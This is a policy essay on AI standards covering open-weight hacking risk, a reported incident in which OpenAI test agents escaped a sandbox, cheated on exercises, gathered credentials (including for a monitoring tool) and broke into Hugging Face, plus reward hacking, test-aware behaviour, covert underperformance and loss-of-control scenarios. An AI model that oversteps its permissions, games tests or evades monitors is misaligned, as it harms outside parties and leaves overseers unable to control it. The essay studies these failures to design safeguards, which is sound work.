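Criminals have already used open-weight models against banks. On 30 September 2026, news emerged that South Korean financial companies had been hacked. Officials attributed the break-ins to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. In *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, Smalley (2026) calls these the first known attacks of their kind on the financial sector. South Korea's president said people could now hack easily even without specialised skills.

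The security company CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was after money and may have spoken Chinese, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). The attacker combined a Chinese hacking tool with several AI models, including GLM-5.3 and one from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, so it is hard to tell how much the attack depended on any one model.

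By mid-October the attacks had affected 16 companies and exposed about 100,000 personal records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). Customers also seem to have lost confidence. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 3 per cent in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion.

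This was a serious crime, but far from a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic give the example of a catastrophe that causes $10 trillion of damage, roughly what the world economy produces in a month. To come close to that, the gang would have to black out several large economies for weeks, probably by wrecking equipment that takes months to replace. Extortionists would have little reason to do this, because they need victims who can pay, and an attack on that scale would lead every major government to pursue them.

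A gang might still do far more damage than it intended. Thousands of organisations run the same software, so an attack that spreads by itself through one common flaw could reach hospitals and water systems the gang had never heard of. An apocalyptic group, or a state at war, could use the same models with no wish to limit the damage.

Open-weight models are getting better at cyberattacks without human help, but their abilities are still limited. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 typically stalled after about 11 steps, even though no defenders were trying to stop it. Five months later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that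 on three new networks with stronger security, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI did about as well as a hosted model that Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has made the best argument for staying calm. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a hosted model called Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it because of its hacking capabilities. GLM-5.3 later made similar capabilities available to everyone, and a few weeks after that, Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed. He thought that if Mythos had leaked in April, there would have been more attacks but no sudden jump in risk.

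"Black October" followed, a flood of newly disclosed flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. He saw only a fine line between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. But he also noted that several things have to go right for an attacker before a flaw does any harm. To exploit a flaw in a web browser, for example, a hacker must also get people to visit a malicious site.

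Two months without a disaster is good evidence about the risk from GLM-5.3, but much weaker evidence about the risk from later models. Based on what is known so far, criminals seem unlikely to cripple several countries with a cyberattack using today's open-weight models. A long blackout in one region is easier to imagine, and it would be a disaster but not a global catastrophe.

### How far behind open models are

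The best open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag on 3 December using a general index of ability. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached its score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177.

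Raschka's figure for Kimi was 64 days when the model's weights came out on 4 November. The figure rises by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so comparisons made at different times can look inconsistent. The research group Epoch AI estimated the general gap at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, according to its *Open-weight models*.

The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, another Epoch AI study, estimated it at six to seven months in October. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on their cybersecurity index, between two OpenAI models from March and April that scored 157 and 162. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through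 most of 2025, and its December results suggest that it has stayed about the same since.

The House committees say it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. They rely on Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos Preview, which was five months old. A five-month lag is only slightly shorter than Epoch AI's estimate, and the difference hardly matters for policy.

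The choice of test may matter more. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare a model for questions they have already seen. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a given score privately well before they release a model, so the time between the first model with a dangerous skill and the first downloadable one may be longer than these figures.

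A standards body could try to widen the gap through customer checks on hosted models. According to the House committees, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. Customer checks would make this harder, but they would not stop a developer from making the same advances by itself.

### What defenders can do in a few months

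AISI describes the gap as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best hosted models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an open-weight model of similar ability.

In 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. One of them was Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes a dramatic change over a few months to more capable models and to better ways of steering them and filtering out false alarms. Criminals got a comparable open-weight model about five months after Anthropic's announcement.

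A standard could turn this one company's choice into a rule. When a hosted model passed an agreed threshold for hacking ability, its developer would have to give defenders access for a set period before selling it widely, and report any flaws the model had found to the software's makers. The standards body would also warn governments that a similar open-weight model was probably months away. Only a few companies build the leading hosted models, so the body could do this without the cooperation of open-weight developers.

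Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. Fixes can also help attackers. Firefox's corrected code, for example, is public before the update reaches users, and anyone can compare it with the old version to find the weakness. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases, and it produced working attacks for about $1,000 each.

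Browsers update themselves within days or weeks, but an electricity company may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update the computers that control its equipment. Some of its equipment may be too old to update. Even among financial companies, which have money and strict regulators, South Korean officials found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 they reviewed.

Even if open-weight models always stay half a year behind the leading models, they will have today's hacking skills in half a year, and defenders will then need to be ready for the next generation. A standards body could help defenders prepare during each half-year of warning, but it could not keep a dangerous skill from criminals for long unless it also controlled releases.

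### Why covering most developers may not be enough

A release standard would have to cover nearly every developer able to build a dangerous model. Suppose twenty such developers each have a 1 per cent chance per year of enabling a disaster, and that complying with the standard cuts each developer's chance to 0.1 per cent.

If the chances are independent, the risk of at least one disaster in a year is one minus the probability that all twenty developers avoid one. If no developer complies, the risk is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18.2 per cent. If eighteen comply, it is 1 − (0.999^18 × 0.99^2), or 3.7 per cent. If all twenty comply, it is 1 − 0.999^20, or 2.0 per cent. Covering eighteen developers therefore achieves about nine-tenths of the reduction in risk that full coverage would.

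This describes accidents fairly well, where each developer's carelessness creates a separate danger, but not deliberate attacks, because attackers can choose which model to use. Suppose each developer's 1 per cent comes from attackers spread evenly across twenty equally useful models. If eighteen or even nineteen of the developers adopt strict safeguards, the attackers can all switch to a model that lacks them, and the total risk stays at about 18.2 per cent.

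| Developers that comply | Yearly risk if each developer's danger is separate | Yearly risk if attackers switch to the laxest model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| Eighteen | 3.7% | About 18.2% |
| All twenty | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Partial coverage works better for synthetic DNA than for downloadable models, as long as attackers can't tell which suppliers screen orders. A gang can download all twenty models and test in private which ones will help with an attack.

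The last column assumes the two holdouts' models are as good as everyone else's. If they are six months behind, attackers who switch to them get only the abilities that the leading models had six months earlier. Persuading the eighteen leading developers to comply would then delay the danger by six months. That would help defenders, but it is very different from the lasting cut of about four-fifths in the middle column.

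### Putting pressure on the holdouts

The trade penalty that Trager and colleagues propose would have little effect on a developer that gives its model away. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had not paid any Chinese developer, so a ban on purchases would not have reduced those developers' revenue from either company.

Banning the use of a model would hurt its developer more. Some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so developers have future income to lose. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. But the committees are mostly worried about American dependence on China, and their proposed ban would apply however safe a Chinese model was. So it would give Z.ai no reason to adopt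 better safeguards, and the gang would ignore it.

Governments can also act earlier by controlling the chips developers need for training. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this overseas access entirely.

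Such a delay would give defenders more time, but it would not affect models that are already public, and it would shrink as developers learned to train equally good models with fewer chips. The rule also depends on who is using the chips, so a Chinese developer cannot escape it by making its models safer. A standards body would instead want any developer that met the standard to be able to get the chips. That would require the United States to supply a rival it is trying to hold back, which it has shown little sign of wanting to do.

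### The case for open release

Restricting open-weight models would also take them away from defenders. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records or details of its security to another company. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, so even a small organisation could afford to test its own network regularly.

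Safeguards on hosted models can hinder defenders, because a request to find a weakness looks much the same whoever sends it. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, used an open-weight model to defend itself during an attack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Lambert also thinks open-weight models help balance attack and defence.

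Open release also spreads power. The owner of a hosted model can change it, raise the price or cut off a customer, but has no such control over a model the customer has already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues note that the French developer Mistral presents its open-weight models as a route to national independence in AI. AISI notes that some safety research requires access to the weights. If a standards body allowed only a few American companies to run capable models, much of the world would see the rule as protection for those companies, and governments elsewhere might refuse to join.

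Another argument is that restrictions come too late. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep AI's hacking abilities away from malicious people, and agreed with them. It is too late to restrict the abilities already in public models, but restrictions could still cover new abilities in models that developers have not yet released.

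Most of these defenders could benefit from restricted access, as Mozilla did, without criminals getting the model too. But deciding who qualifies is difficult. A large software company can easily get onto a list of trusted defenders, while a water utility in a poor country may not know the list exists. Open release removes the need for a list, but it gives the model to everyone, including criminals.

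The argument from defence is much weaker for biology. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a new vaccine takes far longer to develop, make and distribute. Yet current open-weight models have few safeguards in either field. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. A standard could reasonably allow the release of a model with moderate hacking skills but forbid one that gave real help with a pandemic weapon.

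### Releasing models by degrees

Özcan and colleagues propose several levels of openness, with tests of what each model can do determining its level. Most models would stay freely downloadable. For a riskier model with clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download the weights, much as UK Biobank shares medical data only with approved users. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment, without access to the weights.

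There is no common standard for deciding which model belongs at which level. In 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological and other weapons, while DeepSeek freely released a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. Özcan and colleagues would ideally settle such cases with an ISO certificate, but they think ISO is too slow, so they want government AI safety institutes to agree on thresholds and test methods first.

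Assessors should assume in those tests that somebody will remove the safeguards. Before a release, they could retrain the model to stop it refusing requests, give it good hacking tools and see how far it got through a simulated network. Checking a model after publication would be easy, since any institute could download it without asking the developer, but a failing result would then come too late to prevent the release.

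Z.ai has already tried a staged release. It announced that it would withhold GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the testing, and contrasts this temporary limit with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. This shows that a leading Chinese developer will accept some delay for safety. But two weeks is very little time to fix widely used software, and Fasano and colleagues still found the released model easy to misuse.

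A standard could require a longer wait, for example giving defenders three months of access before the weights became public. This would be costly for the developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already two months behind when its weights came out, and another three months would have made it much less attractive to customers. A developer would be unlikely to accept that unless its competitors had to wait too.

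Better technical safeguards could reduce the need for delay. Researchers are working on models that are hard to retrain, and on "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. Özcan and colleagues describe both as promising but at an early stage. Until these methods work, even approved downloads are risky, because a single researcher could make the model public by leaking its weights. The most dangerous models would therefore have to stay in the sandbox, and Özcan and colleagues accept that some may never be safe enough to leave it.

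## AI systems that escape their developer's control

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, without being told to. Safeguards against bioterrorists and criminal gangs are designed for cases where a person means harm and uses the AI model as a tool, but here the agents picked the target themselves while trying to pass a test.

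Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. In the July incident, the agents did act against their developer's intentions. OpenAI stopped them, but only about a week after the break-in.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 exercises. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards and ran the agents in a "sandbox", a set of isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some may have no known solution. The agents looked for ways to cheat on these. They got out of the sandbox, left messages for one another, divided up the work and searched for answers online. About 93 per cent of the exercises they discussed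 were among the 198.

The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold what they needed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for one of the company's security monitoring tools. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did a smaller share.

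Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One hesitated because its task did not cover attacking a real company, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop private data from leaving Hugging Face. The effort was also pointless, because most of the agents already had the answers they needed but wrongly believed that the scoring system would require more.

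People at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem long before the break-in.

| Date (2026) | What happened and who knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training exchange messages and get onto the internet without permission. One team at OpenAI sees some of this. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
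| 4–7 July | Agents overload an internal service. The security team finds that they had taken control of it and repairs it, and testing resumes. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. OpenAI does not notice. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

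OpenAI therefore had more than six weeks of warning. The responders in June knew that the agents were exchanging messages through an internal service, but the leaders who handled the July failure did not realise how important this was.

The public learned the details slowly. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, while OpenAI added only a seven-point update to its earlier announcement. OpenAI's full report came out on 26 August, as did a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

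Other incidents took longer to become public. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. In September, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system during testing, the fourth such case it had made public. Meta has reported a similar incident.

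### Rules for models that are not on sale

The trade penalty that Trager and colleagues propose would threaten a company's sales, but the research model behind the break-in had no customers. A government could still have threatened OpenAI's licence or its other products. Under their proposed licensing system, OpenAI would probably also have had to tell a regulator about the model before training it. But a regulator can punish a company only for breaking a rule, and few rules say what must happen inside a laboratory before a release. Even OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covers models that the company offers to outsiders, and includes internal models only in some cases.

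A standard for internal work could start with monitoring. OpenAI already had software that read its agents' written reasoning and flagged worrying plans, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has tools during training or testing. An inspector could check compliance by comparing a list of the company's test runs with its monitoring records.

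The standard would also need to specify who can stop a test. On 27 June, the responders correctly identified the source of the trouble but still let the test continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule that gives staff who receive a top-priority alert 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. An inspector could check compliance by triggering a fake alert outside working hours and timing the response.

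A duty to report the earlier warnings might have helped much more than a deadline for disclosing the break-in. OpenAI warned Hugging Face within roughly 24 hours of discovering the break-in, so a standard requiring it to do so would have changed little. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, and a similar system for AI could have drawn outside attention to the events of May and June while there was still time to act. It could also have prompted Anthropic and Meta to check their own tests.

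Companies would need a common definition of what to report. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later concluded that the models' behaviour had caused it. A form that asked about the cause could therefore have sent the report to the wrong people. Defining an incident by what happened would be safer, for example that an AI system used a computer or account without its owner's permission. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI has written that it is "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

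A standard for biological or hacking risks would require developers to test their models with the safeguards off, and the July agents escaped during that kind of test. A body that asks for more testing of dangerous abilities also has to say how secure the testing must be, or it could cause the kind of accident it is trying to prevent.

These precautions are expensive but affordable. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running it. The company also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. A company that took these precautions while its rivals took none would fall behind, which is a reason to apply the same rules to all of them.

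### How loss of control could become a catastrophe

The July break-in harmed one company, which recovered. The argument that a later one could be catastrophic starts with how developers train AI. They reward a model for results, such as passing a test, and it learns whatever behaviour earns the reward, which may not be the behaviour they intended. Access, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any purpose, so a system that plans ahead may try to get them even if nobody trained it to. If it was also better than its supervisors at planning and deception, it might hide its actions until they could no longer stop it. It could then copy itself widely, and if it controlled enough infrastructure, it could kill a great many people without wanting to hurt them.

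The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that if AI begins to improve itself as soon as current trends suggest, it would probably "cause everyone to die". He allows that the trends might not continue or that things could go well.

There is now some evidence for the early steps of the argument. OpenAI found that the research model became more inclined to cheat during training, and that the training process rewarded the cheating. Some of the July agents stopped working on their own exercises and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group later. No one had trained them to gather power, but doing so helped them towards their goal.

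The evidence for the later steps is much thinner. The July agents interfered with one another's work, and some spent days attacking Hugging Face to improve a score, though no improvement was possible. A fairly ordinary security alert led to their discovery. A system would have to be far more competent to keep running while governments tried to shut it down.

The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI later found that its model was over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the hacking exercises when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is reassuring, though even very rare behaviour has many chances to occur in a popular product. Some sceptics would add that the agents were only trying to get test answers. They showed no sign of seeking survival or power over people, and a system that cheats on a task may stop when the task ends. The usual reply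 is that an AI system can do great harm in pursuit of a narrow goal if it will do anything to achieve it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). The concern is therefore mostly about systems that do not exist yet. But a standards committee that waited for proof of danger would probably start too late. METR estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete is doubling every few months, and the July agents needed only about two months to go from leaving each other notes to breaking into a company.

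### AI that helps to build AI

How much time remains depends partly on how much AI speeds up its own development. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. OpenAI reported in September that its AI agents were doing three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the risks and hoped for a slowdown.

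Suppose one step of AI progress takes a year, and each step doubles the speed of the next. The second step then takes six months, the third takes three, and any number of further steps would be finished within two years of the start. In reality, something would break this pattern, perhaps a shortage of chips or experiments that can't be sped up. But even two or three such steps would leave very little time to notice a problem, and humans might no longer understand the research they were supposed to supervise.

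In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common international measures for this kind of research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes three areas they could cover:

- how much progress a company is making towards self-improvement, and how much of its research happens without people
- which automated research should trigger immediate human review
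- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

A standard for incident reporting is the easiest of these to write, because other industries already have them and AI companies now have real cases to work from. A standard could also list events that trigger human review, such as an agent changing the software that monitors it or starting an unapproved training run.

Measuring how much research happens without people is much harder. OpenAI's three-to-one figure counts days of work, but a day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a person's, or more. If the two were equal, research would be going four times as fast as it would with people alone, and the published figure does not establish that. Counting the decisions that humans approve would be no better, because a company could pay someone to approve every decision without reviewing it.

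OpenAI said that the international standards "would not be licenses" and that each government would decide whether to put them into law. It has separately asked the US Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments and shared measures of AI self-improvement. Aviation, which OpenAI cites as a precedent, has a similar division of labour, but there a country can restrict flights from another country that falls short of the standards. Without a similar penalty, a government that ignored the AI standards would lose nothing.

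OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. Yet the first of its stated goals is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend), while finding ways to keep people involved. A standard would have to define when such a researcher counts as "fully autonomous", and the company closest to that point would have a strong interest in the definition.

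### What METR found at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks on the most thorough outside attempt to measure AI self-improvement. It examined Anthropic's computing and staffing records, employee surveys, and performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

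News reports made the finding sound broader. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's evidence came mostly from tasks with clear answers, and how well it applies to messier work is uncertain.

The estimate also depends on choices that a standards committee would have to make. Different ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. If a standard had required tighter security once the pace doubled, the committee's choice of method would have determined whether the requirement applied to Anthropic. The committee could choose one method and keep using it, as governments do for inflation. This would treat companies consistently, but the method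 could still be wrong.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the assessment states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, since publishing methods for speeding up research would make the race more dangerous, but the removals mean that readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust.

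METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on that evidence. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss. A standard should guarantee assessors at least this much. It could also let a second team, chosen by neither the company nor the first team, read the full version in a secure room. The second team would only have to say whether it reached the same conclusion, without publishing any secrets.

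METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research in the company's safety policy, so a second opinion would have been useful. METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed it by mid-July, but Anthropic did not say so in its August risk report.

A standard that tied stricter safeguards to such a threshold would have to specify what happens when two well-informed parties disagree about whether a company has crossed it. If the threshold serves as an early warning, the safeguards should probably apply until the doubt is resolved, because missing a warning could do much more harm than spending time and money on unnecessary safeguards.

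### Safety cases

When nobody can define a pass mark for safety, a regulator can ask the developer to argue that its system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Some other industries where failures can kill people already use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about using them for AI "nascent".

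OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Safety cases are usually made much later, before a product goes into use. The paper's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and incident investigations. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings hard-to-predict complications.

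A safety case for the July hacking tests might have claimed that the agents were unlikely to try to escape, that the sandbox would hold them if they tried, that monitoring would detect any escape, and that staff would then stop the test. If each of these four safeguards had a one-in-ten chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all four would fail together only once in 10,000 times.

Every one of them failed. The agents did try to escape. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. The best monitoring was not switched on, and staff who saw warnings let the test continue. These failures were also not independent. An agent skilled enough to get out of a sandbox may also be able to interfere with the software monitoring it, and the July agents had obtained credentials for a security monitoring tool. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report is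 that security controls must be independent of one another.

Writing out the case in advance would still have helped. Anyone who asked for evidence of the third claim would have discovered that the main monitoring system did not cover these tests. An assessor can easily find that kind of gap without being a brilliant AI researcher. Deciding whether agents are likely to try to escape takes much more skill, and even the best experts may not know. A standards body could therefore require safety cases now and check that the evidence in them is real, while admitting that it cannot always judge whether the argument succeeds.

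A standard could draw partly on policies that developers already have. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 overview, counted twelve companies with published policies on testing models for severe risks and protecting against them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. An assessor could ask for a separate safety case at each of these stages.

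### Why no test can guarantee alignment

Rules about monitoring, reporting and stopping tell people what to do, and an inspector can check whether they have done it. It would be far better to certify that the AI system itself will never act against its developer's intentions, but nobody knows how to do that.

Part of the difficulty is that a model will face far more situations in use than assessors can test. Suppose that assessors put a model through 10,000 realistic situations in which it could misbehave, and it never does. By a standard statistical rule, they could be 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such situations. If the model then faced a billion of them, a rate just below that limit would mean nearly 300,000 failures. Most would be trivial, but if even one could be catastrophic, the perfect test score would give little assurance that the model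 is safe.

That calculation is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. The July agents reasoned at length about how the test would score them. A model that can do this might behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

OpenAI's response to the break-in is evidence both for and against relying on tests. The company built a new test that measures how likely a model is to attack computer systems during the hacking exercises. It also ran its monitoring software on the behaviour from July and found it very effective at flagging the agents' actions.

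OpenAI can now measure this behaviour. Other developers could run similar tests, and a standards body could require them to. However, the monitoring software's success on the July records is weak evidence that it would catch new kinds of misbehaviour, because OpenAI had used hindsight from its investigation to make the software better at recognising this kind.

It would have been hard to put this test into a standard before staff noticed the behaviour, because tests of alignment mostly catch faults that someone has already imagined. Covert underperformance also matters for self-improvement, because developers want AI to do more of the research on alignment. If the models secretly do that research badly, the evidence in a safety case could be weak without the people who wrote it knowing.

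### The danger of false assurance

A certificate that people misunderstand can be worse than no certificate. Suppose 100 models apply for a certificate, and 10 of them would try to escape given the chance. A test that catches half of those 10 leaves 5 dangerous models among the 95 that pass. This halves the danger if everyone stays as careful as before. But companies may give certified models more access to sensitive systems. If that access doubled each dangerous model's chance of doing serious harm, the total danger would return to its original level, and a larger increase would push it above that level.

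OpenAI's sandbox shows how this could happen. The company says it had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident. A certificate to that effect would have been accurate, but the agents would still have got out. The certificate might also have made the on-call staff in June even more confident that they could let the test continue.

Outside checks can't guarantee alignment, but giving them up for that reason would be a mistake. Without an outside body, governments and customers have to rely on what companies say about their own models, which can also be falsely reassuring. An outside inspector in June 2026 could have discovered that monitoring did not cover the hacking tests, and one with access to incident records could have asked why nobody had followed up the late-May warning.

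A certificate should state specific findings that an inspector can support, such as "During the inspection on 3 March, staff paused a test run within 30 minutes of an alert", because nobody can support the claim that a model is safe. It could also list what the assessors did not test, apply only to one version of a model in one setting, and lapse after a serious incident until someone had investigated. A politician or an advertiser might still shorten this to "certified safe", so the standards body would need the power to correct companies that did so.

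Process rules help most when a failure leaves time to recover, as it did in July. Quick detection and a clear right to stop would probably have prevented much of that damage. They would do little against a system that could hide from its monitors and resist being switched off, because people might not be able to recover from the first failure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A standards body could help to check such a limit once governments had agreed on one. Until then, it should refuse any developer's request to certify such a system.

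## Military and secret state programmes

Armed forces and intelligence agencies can cause a global catastrophe in ways that no company can, but the IAIO's proposed remit covers only civilian AI. If OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face from a classified army laboratory, the IAIO would not have inspected that laboratory, and the public might never have found out about the break-in.

Nuclear command is the clearest example. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, which investigators later traced to sunlight reflecting off clouds. AI that sorted warnings faster might give leaders more time to think, but an officer who had learned to trust it might be less willing to overrule it. Weapons that choose their own targets add to the danger of rapid escalation, and an army can launch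 them in huge numbers because it doesn't need a pilot for each one.

State hackers can do damage far beyond their target. In 2017 Russian military intelligence spread a destructive program called NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software, and it crippled shipping and drug companies around the world. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion, a thousandth of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic give as an example of a global catastrophe. A state's biological weapons could do far more harm.

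Trager and colleagues accept that competition can be much fiercer between armed forces than between companies, and they suspect that states behind in a race have the strongest reason to cut corners. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists went ahead with the first nuclear test although they believed there was a small chance it would ignite the atmosphere.

### Where civilian rules stop

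Existing agreements on aviation and AI have the same gap as the IAIO.

| Agreement | What it leaves out | What it still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention on civil aviation (1944) | State aircraft, including those in military, customs and police service | "Due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft |
| EU AI Act (2024) | AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Compliance if the same system also has civilian uses |
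| Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) | National defence; members may also exempt national security work | Respect for international law, including human rights law, in national security work |

Aviation shows how little a civilian body can do when an armed force causes the harm. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people, ICAO's members agreed to an amendment barring states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Before it took effect in 1998, an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. ICAO investigated, but it had no authority over the US Navy.

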